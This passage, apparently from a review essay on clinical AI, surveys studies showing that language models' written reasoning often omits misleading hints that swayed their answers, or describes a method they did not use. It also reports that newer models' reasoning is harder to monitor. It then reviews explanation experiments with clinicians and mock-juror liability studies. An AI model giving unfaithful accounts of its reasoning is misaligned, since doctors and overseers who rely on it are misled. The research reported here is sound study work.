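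| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after invented evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Final answer did not mention the evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Final answer did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

In their full reasoning, R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b failed to mention the misleading sentence much less often, in only 2 to 19 percent of cases. OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's full reasoning, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for it. The zeros that Afolabi and colleagues found for ChatGPT-5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 may therefore partly reflect the short answers they collected. But doctors usually see only the short answer or a summary, as Lack and colleagues complained, so the omissions there are the ones that affect them.

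The figures for final answers include cases in which the model wasn't swayed by the misleading sentence and had little reason to mention it. The model had chosen the wrong option in only 2 to 15 percent of the final answers that didn't mention invented evidence, but in 61 to 88 percent of those that didn't mention a bare assertion. A doctor can't tell what such an omission means unless she already knows what was in the record.

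The apparent source of the sentence also mattered. A bare assertion raised GPT-5.4's chance of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points if it seemed to come from an authority, but by only 4 if it seemed to come from the patient. A mistaken diagnosis in a hospital record would presumably seem to come from an authority.

### Removing the findings a model cites

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, published in September 2026, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi tested AI models on 150 MedQA questions. They had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer, deleted those concepts from the question one at a time, and calculated the share of deletions that changed the answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 60 percent on the question about a newborn with heart anomalies, because deleting three of its five concepts changed its answer. The average across all six models, which date from 2024 to early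 2026, was 23.3 percent.

Cited concepts were less likely to affect the answer when it was correct (21.2 percent) than when it was wrong (39.8 percent).

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Concepts that mattered, correct answers | Concepts that mattered, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 21% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 9% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 30% | 52% |
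| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 23% | 35% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 20% | 50% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 25% | 32% |

Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models take shortcuts. They compare the models to a student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will do well in exams and can recite good reasons afterwards, but will miss the patient whose heart tracing points to something else.

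Consistency was no better as a guide. When the researchers put each question to each model ten times, models that repeated their answers more consistently tended to be less affected by removals (a correlation of −0.47). The researchers conclude that a model may repeat an answer because it takes the same shortcut each time.

A simpler explanation for both results is that the model was unsure of some answers. A model that is unsure of an answer is more likely to get it wrong, to vary it between runs, and to change it after any disturbance, whether or not the deleted concept mattered. OpenBioLLM-8B gave its most common answer in 73 percent of runs on average. If asked the same question twice under those conditions, it would give two different answers at least 27 percent of the time. Removing a concept changed its answer 28 percent of the time, so the removals themselves may have had no effect.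 Bolla and colleagues describe no comparison with unchanged questions that could settle this. Chance can't explain the whole result, since MedGemma-27B gave its usual answer in 96 percent of runs and still changed it after 23 percent of removals.

In the newborn's case, two of the three concepts that passed were DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid function. The case as printed doesn't mention DiGeorge syndrome, and low parathyroid hormone appears only as an answer option, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted.

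They also warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. Two models gave the same answer 81 percent of the time on average, but only 8.8 percent of the concepts cited by either model were cited by both. However, when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the concepts it cited overlapped by only 3 to 13 percent, even though its explanations were similar in meaning. The method may have counted "fast pulse" and "tachycardia" as different reasons.

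The study therefore gives a weak estimate of how many cited reasons affect a model's answer, but it shows that measuring accuracy can't replace testing faithfulness. MiniMax-M2.5 answered 83 percent of the questions correctly, yet when it was right, deleting a concept it had cited almost never changed its answer.

### Why a removal may change nothing

A fact can matter to a diagnosis even if deleting it makes no difference, because other facts may support the same conclusion. Afolabi and colleagues include an example about a baby boy with a rare immune disorder. The model cited his "recurrent bacterial infections". When the researchers blacked out that phrase, the model kept its diagnosis, as a doctor would have. The next sentence still mentioned that he had been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections, and he also had silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which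 point strongly to the disorder.

A test that looks only for changes in multiple-choice answers misses smaller effects. If someone deleted the contraceptive pill from the woman's record, a model's estimate of her risk might fall from 2 percent to 1.5 percent while its recommendation stayed the same. The test would count the pill as irrelevant even though it influenced the estimate. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the reasoning. Removing several related facts together, or replacing a fact with its opposite, would be a stronger test.

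Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested other kinds of edit to the reasoning of 14 models, none newer than 2025. They cut the reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, or replaced a decisive word, then had the model continue from the edited text. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the 14 models the change was within 1.6 percentage points. Individual answers could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. The models also still had the full question, so they could have worked out the answer again.

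The team also changed clinical details in the questions. When they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug. Among the 11 models whose reasoning the team could read, the reasoning omitted the new detail and the answer stayed the same in 73 percent of cases. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. The omission is more troubling than the unchanged answer, because a doctor who reads that a model considered an acute illness will assume that the record described one. However, a model may take a detail into account without writing it down.

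Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, and "unfaithful" if it also misdescribes what did drive the answer. They claim to have shown only that the reasoning was decorative.

### Whether an unmentioned hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse false reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, so any readable account of it has to leave things out.

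Researchers ran hint tests on three small models from 2024 and 2025, using general questions instead of medical ones. By the usual standard, at least 80 percent of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with unfaithful reasoning. They then replaced all of that reasoning with three dots. In many of the experiments this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, and in one it changed 60 percent. In those cases the reasoning had helped produce the answer even though it omitted the hint.

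They also generated many responses to each question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 responses in nearly 90 percent of cases. The other two models did so in less than half of cases. When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting, generating more responses made little difference for any of the models.

Linzmayer and Elhadad found medical evidence for the same view. They took 40 pieces of reasoning in which R1-14B had adopted a wrong option without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each one off at various points, then gave the model the opening part and the original question, without the misleading sentence, and had it finish the reasoning 30 times. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model arrived at the wrong option, so the written steps had carried the sentence's influence without mentioning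 it. When the sentence had been invented evidence, about a third of the reasoning was enough for the model to choose the wrong option half the time. When it had been a bare assertion, this took nearly three quarters.

This is a good objection to the claim that written reasoning is mere decoration, but it doesn't help a doctor much, because she reads one response, not 16. If a model calls the woman's pain a muscle strain because an old note did, the old note is the critical cause, and reasoning that omits it fails the condition of completeness. The doctor would mistake a repetition of the old note's diagnosis for a second opinion.

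The most direct evidence comes from tracing a model's internal computation. Barez and colleagues describe work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adds 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a remembered pattern for the digits, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The explanation was false as well as incomplete. Tracing is slow and hard to apply to large models or long pieces of reasoning, so it can't yet be used routinely to check a diagnosis.

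### Harder cases and newer models

A model may not need written reasoning to answer an exam question. In the study by Xu and colleagues, nine models did about as well when they answered directly as when they reasoned first (the median difference was 0.4 percentage points). That may explain why damaging the reasoning did little harm. On problems too hard to solve in one go, a model may have to use its written steps as working notes, and its answer will then depend on them.

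Bolla and colleagues found some support for this. For MiniMax-M2.5, 3.5 percent of the cited concepts mattered on easy questions, compared with 38 percent on hard ones. But only 23 questions counted as hard, meaning that many of the models got them wrong. Models' answers also vary more on hard questions, so chance could again explain part of the rise. And written steps can help for reasons unrelated to their content. For example, Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained models that solved some problems better when they produced rows of dots before the answer.

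The long record of a real patient with several illnesses may be a better test than an exam question, because a model may have to work through the record in stages. None of these studies used such records, and none included a model released in the second half of 2026.

Developers' reports on their newest models are discouraging in some respects. According to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and less faithful in some situations. The model can also do many more tasks without written reasoning. If that trend continues, fewer medical cases will be so hard that a model needs to write out its reasoning. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning in its models, though less in the more powerful ones.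 Google DeepMind described the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as readable and informative but harder to monitor than before, and the company doesn't routinely publish faithfulness tests. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of such tests.

They also cite a more hopeful study by Mayne and colleagues, which evaluated 18 leading models and found that their explanations of their own answers help to predict their behaviour. A doctor can do a rougher check herself. If a model attributes the woman's low risk to her normal oxygen level, the doctor can enter a lower level and run the model again. One run could mislead her, because answers vary by chance, but several would show whether the oxygen level affects the answer, even if the written reasoning is unfaithful.

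## Whether stated reasons help clinicians catch a wrong AI diagnosis

A busy doctor will usually just read a model's reasons, and will seldom run it several times to test them. If a colleague's reasons are useful because they let her check the diagnosis, then seeing a program's reasons should make her more likely to accept its diagnosis when it is right and to reject it when it is wrong. The FDA's independent-review criterion rests on this expectation, and Wei and colleagues built it into their model of the "AI Colleague". Experiments since 2020 have found some evidence that explanations help people accept correct advice, but very little evidence that they help people reject wrong advice.

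### What an experiment has to compare

Researchers can test the prediction by having doctors diagnose cases without AI, with an AI's diagnosis alone, and with the diagnosis plus an explanation. The test has to include cases where the AI's diagnosis is wrong, and the researchers have to analyse those cases separately. Otherwise an explanation can look useful when it only makes the AI more persuasive.

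Suppose a program is right about 80 of 100 patients, and doctors who reject a wrong diagnosis always find the right one.

| | Diagnosis alone | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses accepted (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
| Patients diagnosed correctly (of 100) | 80 | 83 |

The explanation raises overall accuracy, but it also leads doctors to accept five more of the program's mistakes. If the program were right about only 50 patients and doctors behaved the same way, the explanation would lower the number of correct diagnoses from about 69 to 61.

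### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) describes a study in which 302 people from 41 countries, just over half of them board-certified dermatologists, diagnosed images of pigmented skin lesions, first unaided and then with support. When a program displayed its probability for each of seven possible diagnoses, accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 percent. Showing similar images with known diagnoses did not help, and participants increasingly ignored them.

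The researchers then altered the probabilities so that the program favoured a random wrong diagnosis. The median gain of 9.5 percent became a loss of 6.3 percent, and participants at every level of experience were susceptible. Tschandl and colleagues did not test whether an explanation would have protected them.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The clinicians saw simulated machine-learning recommendations, one in three of which was wrong. Some recommendations came with no explanation, and some with a placebo explanation that the program used the patient's diagnostic codes. Others listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the program, or gave experts' prescribing rules, such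 as favouring sedating drugs for a patient with insomnia. Five specialists had scored each possible choice from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Average score | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians scored 0.357 without any recommendation. Correct recommendations did not significantly improve the score, whatever the explanation. Wrong recommendations lowered it, and it was lowest when the explanation listed facts from the patient's history.

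The score of 0.262 was significantly below the score without AI, but not significantly below the 0.298 for wrong advice with no explanation. The explanations therefore failed to protect the clinicians, but the study does not establish whether any of them did additional harm. Lack and colleagues go further than this result supports when they cite the study as evidence that some explanations make doctors more likely to follow wrong advice.

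In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to read eight chest X-rays each. Every X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled it as AI advice for some doctors.

| Response to the two wrong pieces of advice | Radiologists | Other doctors |
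|---|---|---|
| Made a wrong diagnosis both times | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected the advice both times | 28% | 17% |

The label made no difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as often. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so some of the errors may reflect hard cases rather than misplaced trust.

McCradden and Stedman cite these three studies as evidence that explanations can make decisions worse, but only Jacobs and colleagues compared wrong advice with and without an explanation. The other two studies show that wrong advice misleads doctors, but they don't show whether explaining the advice prevents this.

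*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger test. In 13 American states, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw predictions from a standard program and from a deliberately biased one, and about half also saw heat maps. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent.

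| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction alone | With a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard program | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased program | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, but this could be chance, because the confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. The maps may have helped somewhat, but they clearly did not reverse the whole loss.

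According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had a good reason to distrust the program. Lack and colleagues doubt that even faithful explanations would lead readers to reject wrong answers, and this trial is the best medical evidence for that doubt.

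### Language-model explanations of skin disease

Heat maps require interpretation, so a written explanation might work better. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Image classifiers diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Participants saw the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images, or a paragraph of explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

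In one experiment, 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 moles were melanomas. The program was right about ten and wrong about two.

| Change in laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points | Program right | Program wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

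Formats that helped more when the program was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Compared with the diagnosis alone, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the program was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate program, the explanation would improve overall accuracy only if the program was right more than about 58 percent of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3).

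The classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V wrote a justification for whatever it decided, so the reasons could be plausible without reflecting how the classifier reached its decision. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Anyone who checked the photograph might well have agreed with that description, and a layperson would not know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely described signs that were not there, but often relied on ambiguous ones.

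In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5 percent of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was largest with the diagnosis alone (25.8 points) and smallest with the written explanation (17.7), though this difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice barely changed accuracy, whatever its format.

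Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's interpretation that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against her training, so she catches a bad explanation. But the diagnosis these physicians had in mind was usually wrong. A physician who is right about one time in nine has little accuracy to lose, and could replace her own wrong diagnosis with the program's without changing her score. A better measure of resistance to the AI's errors would be how often physicians adopted its wrong diagnosis.

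On the same task, 320 medical students relied on the AI somewhat more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, so expertise probably offers some protection. The experiment with laypeople can't establish this because telling a melanoma from a mole is much easier than naming a disease from scratch.

Written explanations had one clear benefit for the physicians. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 when they worked without AI. This held even when the program was wrong. A doctor who knows she is probably wrong can order another test or refer the patient to a dermatologist, but participants in the experiment could do neither. They also had no medical history and could not examine the patient.

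### Other studies from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Catalina Gomez and colleagues studied glaucoma referrals in primary care, where users may find an AI program's reasons hard to judge because the program is based on specialist knowledge they don't have. Lack and colleagues cite this study and the one by Jabbour's team as evidence that explanations affect how much weight clinicians give AI advice but don't necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect.

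Studies of medical images have found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent without AI and 87.7 percent with its prediction. When they also saw a heat map, accuracy was 88.5 percent, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

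*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared several ways of explaining AI diagnoses from X-rays. About half of the physicians trusted the AI's false diagnoses with every method. Physicians made the most false diagnoses of their own when they saw heat maps. The best method combined a box around the finding with a written report, but even then 32 percent of the physicians' diagnoses were false and another 20 percent were partly false. Each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per method, so small differences between methods mean little.

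Doctors nevertheless want explanations. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists assessed how far lung cancers had spread, with help from a simulated AI system. All three kinds of explanation made them more willing to adopt the system, and they considered the explanations useful for confirming or challenging its advice. Their opinions can't show whether they would catch more errors, since the radiologists in the 2021 chest X-ray study distrusted advice labelled as AI but followed it anyway.

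*Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what makes a language model's clinical reasoning impressive to doctors. Language models and physicians with different levels of expertise analyzed nine cases, covering which questions to ask the patient, the diagnosis and the principles of treatment. Another 37 physicians scored and ranked the analyses, and the researchers used the results to calculate how capable each model appeared.

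Doctors judged models with higher scores on standard medical tests to be more capable, but perceived capability rose by less as scores increased. A doctor who relies on her impression may therefore underrate the difference between a good model and a better one. The study measured how doctors judge a model in general, and that judgment may not help them recognise a particular case in which the model is wrong.

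To show whether an AI system's stated reasons help doctors, a trial has to compare its advice with and without them. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, proposed a plan and used an AI system. The trial randomised whether the patient was a white man or a Black woman, but not whether the system gave reasons. Such a trial can show whether AI changes doctors' decisions and whether the change depends on the patient, but not what the reasons add.

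### Expertise and reasons that a doctor can check

Wrong advice usually made people less accurate in these studies, but the results differ on how much expertise protected them. In the 2020 skin cancer study, the least experienced participants changed their diagnosis in 26.0 percent of cases and experts in 14.7 percent, but faulty AI misled both groups. More than a quarter of the radiologists in the 2021 X-ray study were wrong both times they received wrong advice. Unlike these groups, the primary care physicians resisted wrong advice, perhaps because their accuracy was low to begin with.

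Less expert doctors may also gain more from good explanations. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 doctors correct advice on X-rays, with or without a mark showing where the finding was. The mark improved internal and emergency medicine doctors' performance by 5.7 percent. Radiologists improved by 3.4 percent, which could have been chance. Because all the advice was correct, it is unclear whether the marks helped doctors see the finding or just made them more willing to agree.

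The kind of explanation also matters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues that compared explanations based on features of the particular image with explanations based on typical examples. Radiologists were more accurate, and more receptive to the AI's advice, when the explanation concerned the particular image. In the antidepressant study, clinicians could apply the prescribing rules to the patient, and scores under wrong advice were highest with those rules, though the difference was not significant.

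These results fit the idea that a reason is most useful when the reader can check it against the patient. The woman's doctor can see at once if a program has overlooked the contraceptive pill. If the program cites the tender ribs, the fact is true, but the doctor has to know how little it proves. If the program's only reason is that the results resemble those of low-risk patients, the doctor has almost nothing to check.

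The asymmetrical mole, like the tender ribs, was a real finding that did not support the conclusion. Jacobs, Jabbour, Xu and their teams did not test explanations that revealed missing or wrong facts about the patient. Such explanations seem most likely to help, so their results may understate the value of explanations in practice.

People may not check a reason even when they can. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested explanations on visual puzzles, where everything needed to check the answer was on the screen. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.67 percent of the time both before and after they saw its explanation. In a study of paediatric care that Lack and colleagues cite, many participants did not notice that two explanations prioritised opposite features.

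### Ways to reduce automation bias

One proposal is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Gaube and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that doctors usually ask for a colleague's opinion after reviewing a case themselves. If they see the AI's diagnosis first, they may look for findings that confirm it instead of making a full assessment.

In their dermatology experiments, Xu and colleagues showed participants the AI's advice either before or after they made their own diagnosis. They counted participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who received written explanations, showing the advice first raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points. The researchers also report that laypeople and physicians both did worse with wrong advice when they saw it first. They call this "clear evidence" for having the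 human diagnose first.

The evidence for having physicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's is not clear-cut. Final accuracy across all cases was about the same in either order. The measure of deference is also crude, because it counts physicians as deferential even if they would have misdiagnosed the difficult cases without help. The case for committing first rests as much on people's known tendency to anchor on a suggestion as on the size of these effects.

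The experiment can't show how much extra time this order takes, because the researchers had everyone make two decisions to equalise the effort. The skin cancer study gives a rough idea. Participants averaged 5.6 seconds to diagnose an image unaided and another 4.6 seconds to reconsider with the program's probabilities, so the second look nearly doubled the time. When they were shown similar images instead of probabilities, they took 16.5 seconds to reconsider and their accuracy did not improve. A real scan takes much longer to read than a single photograph of a mole, and a doctor on a busy shift may not be willing to read it twice.

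The doctor could save time by consulting the program only when she was unsure. Experts in the skin cancer study gained 13.4 percent from AI when they lacked confidence in their diagnosis and nothing when they were confident, because they were then usually right. But this would not help a doctor who was confidently wrong. If she was sure the woman had strained a muscle, she would never ask the program about a clot.

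Another option is to show a short reason when the AI agrees with the doctor and a fuller one when it disagrees, as Xu and colleagues suggest. They also propose automatically requesting a second human opinion if the AI's advice substantially changes the doctor's assessment. This would concentrate the doctor's time on disagreements, but it would miss cases where the doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

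Such mistakes will be more common if doctors tell the program what they think. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports simulations in which language models shifted towards a clinician's proposed diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. If the woman's doctor typed "probably a muscle strain" into a chatbot, the chatbot's agreement would be weak support for that diagnosis. The software should therefore produce its diagnosis before it receives the doctor's.

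In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that "cognitive forcing functions", which make people engage with a decision instead of just accepting the AI's answer, can reduce overreliance. Lack and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that people tend to prefer tools that allow a superficial review. A hospital that lets staff choose the most convenient design may therefore end up with the one that catches the fewest errors.

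Software can also withhold a diagnosis that is likely to be wrong, which takes none of the doctor's time. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians treating simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate AI advice lowered the accuracy of their treatment decisions to 50 percent. When the program could abstain, accuracy was 55 percent, slightly below what clinicians achieved alone, but more patients went without treatment they needed, especially when the clinician had not used AI before. Clinicians may have taken an abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. The woman's doctor could make the same mistake and send her home when the program had abstained because it could not rule out a clot.

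## How mock jurors and medical experts judge doctors who follow or reject AI

A doctor who overrides an AI system also has to consider how the decision will look if she turns out to be wrong. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that ignoring the system increases her legal risk, at least when the system was right. Most of the doctors Mansi and Riedl interviewed expected that ignoring a system that disagreed with them would reduce their risk.

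### Why researchers use imaginary lawsuits

As of December 2026, no widely reported English-language judgment had decided whether a doctor was negligent to follow or reject a diagnostic AI system. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, says medical AI is fairly new and few injury claims have led to judicial opinions. In Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026), the chairman of a large malpractice insurer sees almost no precedent for holding AI accountable. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and the rest can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

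The Alabama heart-screening case comes closest. Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* reproduces the state supreme court's 2023 opinion. Josh Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic to find out whether he had inherited the kind of heart defect that killed his father. The clinic sent his measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result normal or abnormal according to set protocols. It labelled his heart ultrasound normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner then gave him "a clean bill of health". He died 17 days later of an inherited disease of the heart muscle. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died.

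HeartWise, the developer, defeated the negligence claim against it, partly because interpreting the results was the clinic's job. But the court revived a fraud claim about how HeartWise had described its program. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors on procedural grounds and sent the case back, so it never decided whether the doctors were careless to rely on the report.

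Courts elsewhere may have gone further. *Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition* examines 17 disputes over AI-assisted diagnosis in children, using judicial documents and expert appraisals. It attributes the misdiagnosis to the algorithm in seven disputes and to the hospital or doctor in another seven. According to the paper, liability fell on the wrong party in 11. The figures are hard to interpret because the paper counts only 12 disputes as misdiagnoses but assigns a cause of misdiagnosis to all 17. It is also unclear how many of the disputes a court decided.

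### When AI flags what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the best-known mock-juror experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) reports that the team recruited 1,334 American adults. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan, then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff (the patient or the family).

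The researchers varied what participants learned about AI. In one version there was no AI, and in others the AI had either also missed the abnormality or flagged it. Some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

| Share who sided with the plaintiff | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 64% or 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 64% or 65% |
| AI also missed it, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
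| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

For lung cancer, the figures in the first two rows were 63.5 and 65.2 percent, but Cheng and Shroff are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which row. Either way, a radiologist who contradicted a correct AI flag did worse than one who made the same mistake without AI, by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 or 15 for the cancer. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The study found no matching benefit from agreeing with the AI, because the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance.

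The error rate in the third row was a false omission rate of 1 percent, which means that one in every 100 scans the AI marked as clear was abnormal. Participants also became more lenient towards a radiologist who had rejected a correct flag when they learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms (a false discovery rate of 50 percent).

Bernstein's explanation is that people think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they know AI makes mistakes. This explanation fits the results for false alarms better than those for omissions. An AI system that is correct on 99 of every 100 scans it clears looks very accurate, so a juror could reasonably conclude that if it missed the bleed, the scan must have been hard to read.

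The false alarms are also a weaker excuse than the participants seem to have thought. If half of all flags are correct, a flagged scan has a 50 percent chance of showing a bleed before the radiologist looks at it, which is a strong reason to look again. A 2 percent chance of a clot was enough to make the decision about the woman with chest pain difficult. The false alarms would help defend a radiologist who had checked the scan carefully and disagreed with the flag, but not one who had only glanced at it.

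### Reading the scan twice

In a 2026 study in *Nature Health*, the same group tested whether extra care would help. AJMC's *AI in Radiology* (2026) describes the imaginary patient as a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor ordered a CT scan to rule out a brain bleed before giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make bleeding worse. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed.

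In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. Penn State reports that nearly 75 percent of the 282 participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 percent for the radiologist who read it twice.

That 53 percent is close to the 56 percent in the earlier experiment without AI, so two readings may remove most of the AI penalty. The comparison is rough because the samples were different. The second radiologist had both looked at the scan twice and formed an opinion independently of the AI, and the study did not test these separately, so it is unclear which persuaded the participants.

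Xu and colleagues had proposed the same order in their dermatology experiments to make doctors less deferential to AI. The mock jurors' judgments give doctors a second reason to adopt it, even though the extra reading made no difference to the patient in this hypothetical case. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes the choice as a trade-off between reading time and legal risk that each practice must make for itself.

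### Accepting or rejecting a recommended dose

In the radiology studies, the AI's flag was always right. A different experiment examined AI treatment advice that sometimes departed from normal practice. Negligence law protects doctors who keep to the standard of care, so some legal scholars had predicted that it would discourage them from following such advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this prediction on Americans in March 2020 and found little support for it (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021).

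In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and extended it to Germany. They recruited physicians as well as laypeople in Germany because courts there appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. After excluding people who did not finish or failed attention checks, they had 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

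All participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's usual AI system about her chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants imagined themselves as jurors or, if they were physicians, as medical experts, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

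| Average rating | US laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice (first row) than to reject it (last row). When it recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting the advice (third row) and rejecting it (second row) got similar ratings.

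In the American data, the AI's support raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 whichever dose she gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 whether or not the AI agreed. When the AI advises against standard care, a doctor can have only one of these advantages, so her two choices receive nearly equal ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues call this pattern "Follow Both" and think it describes all three groups.

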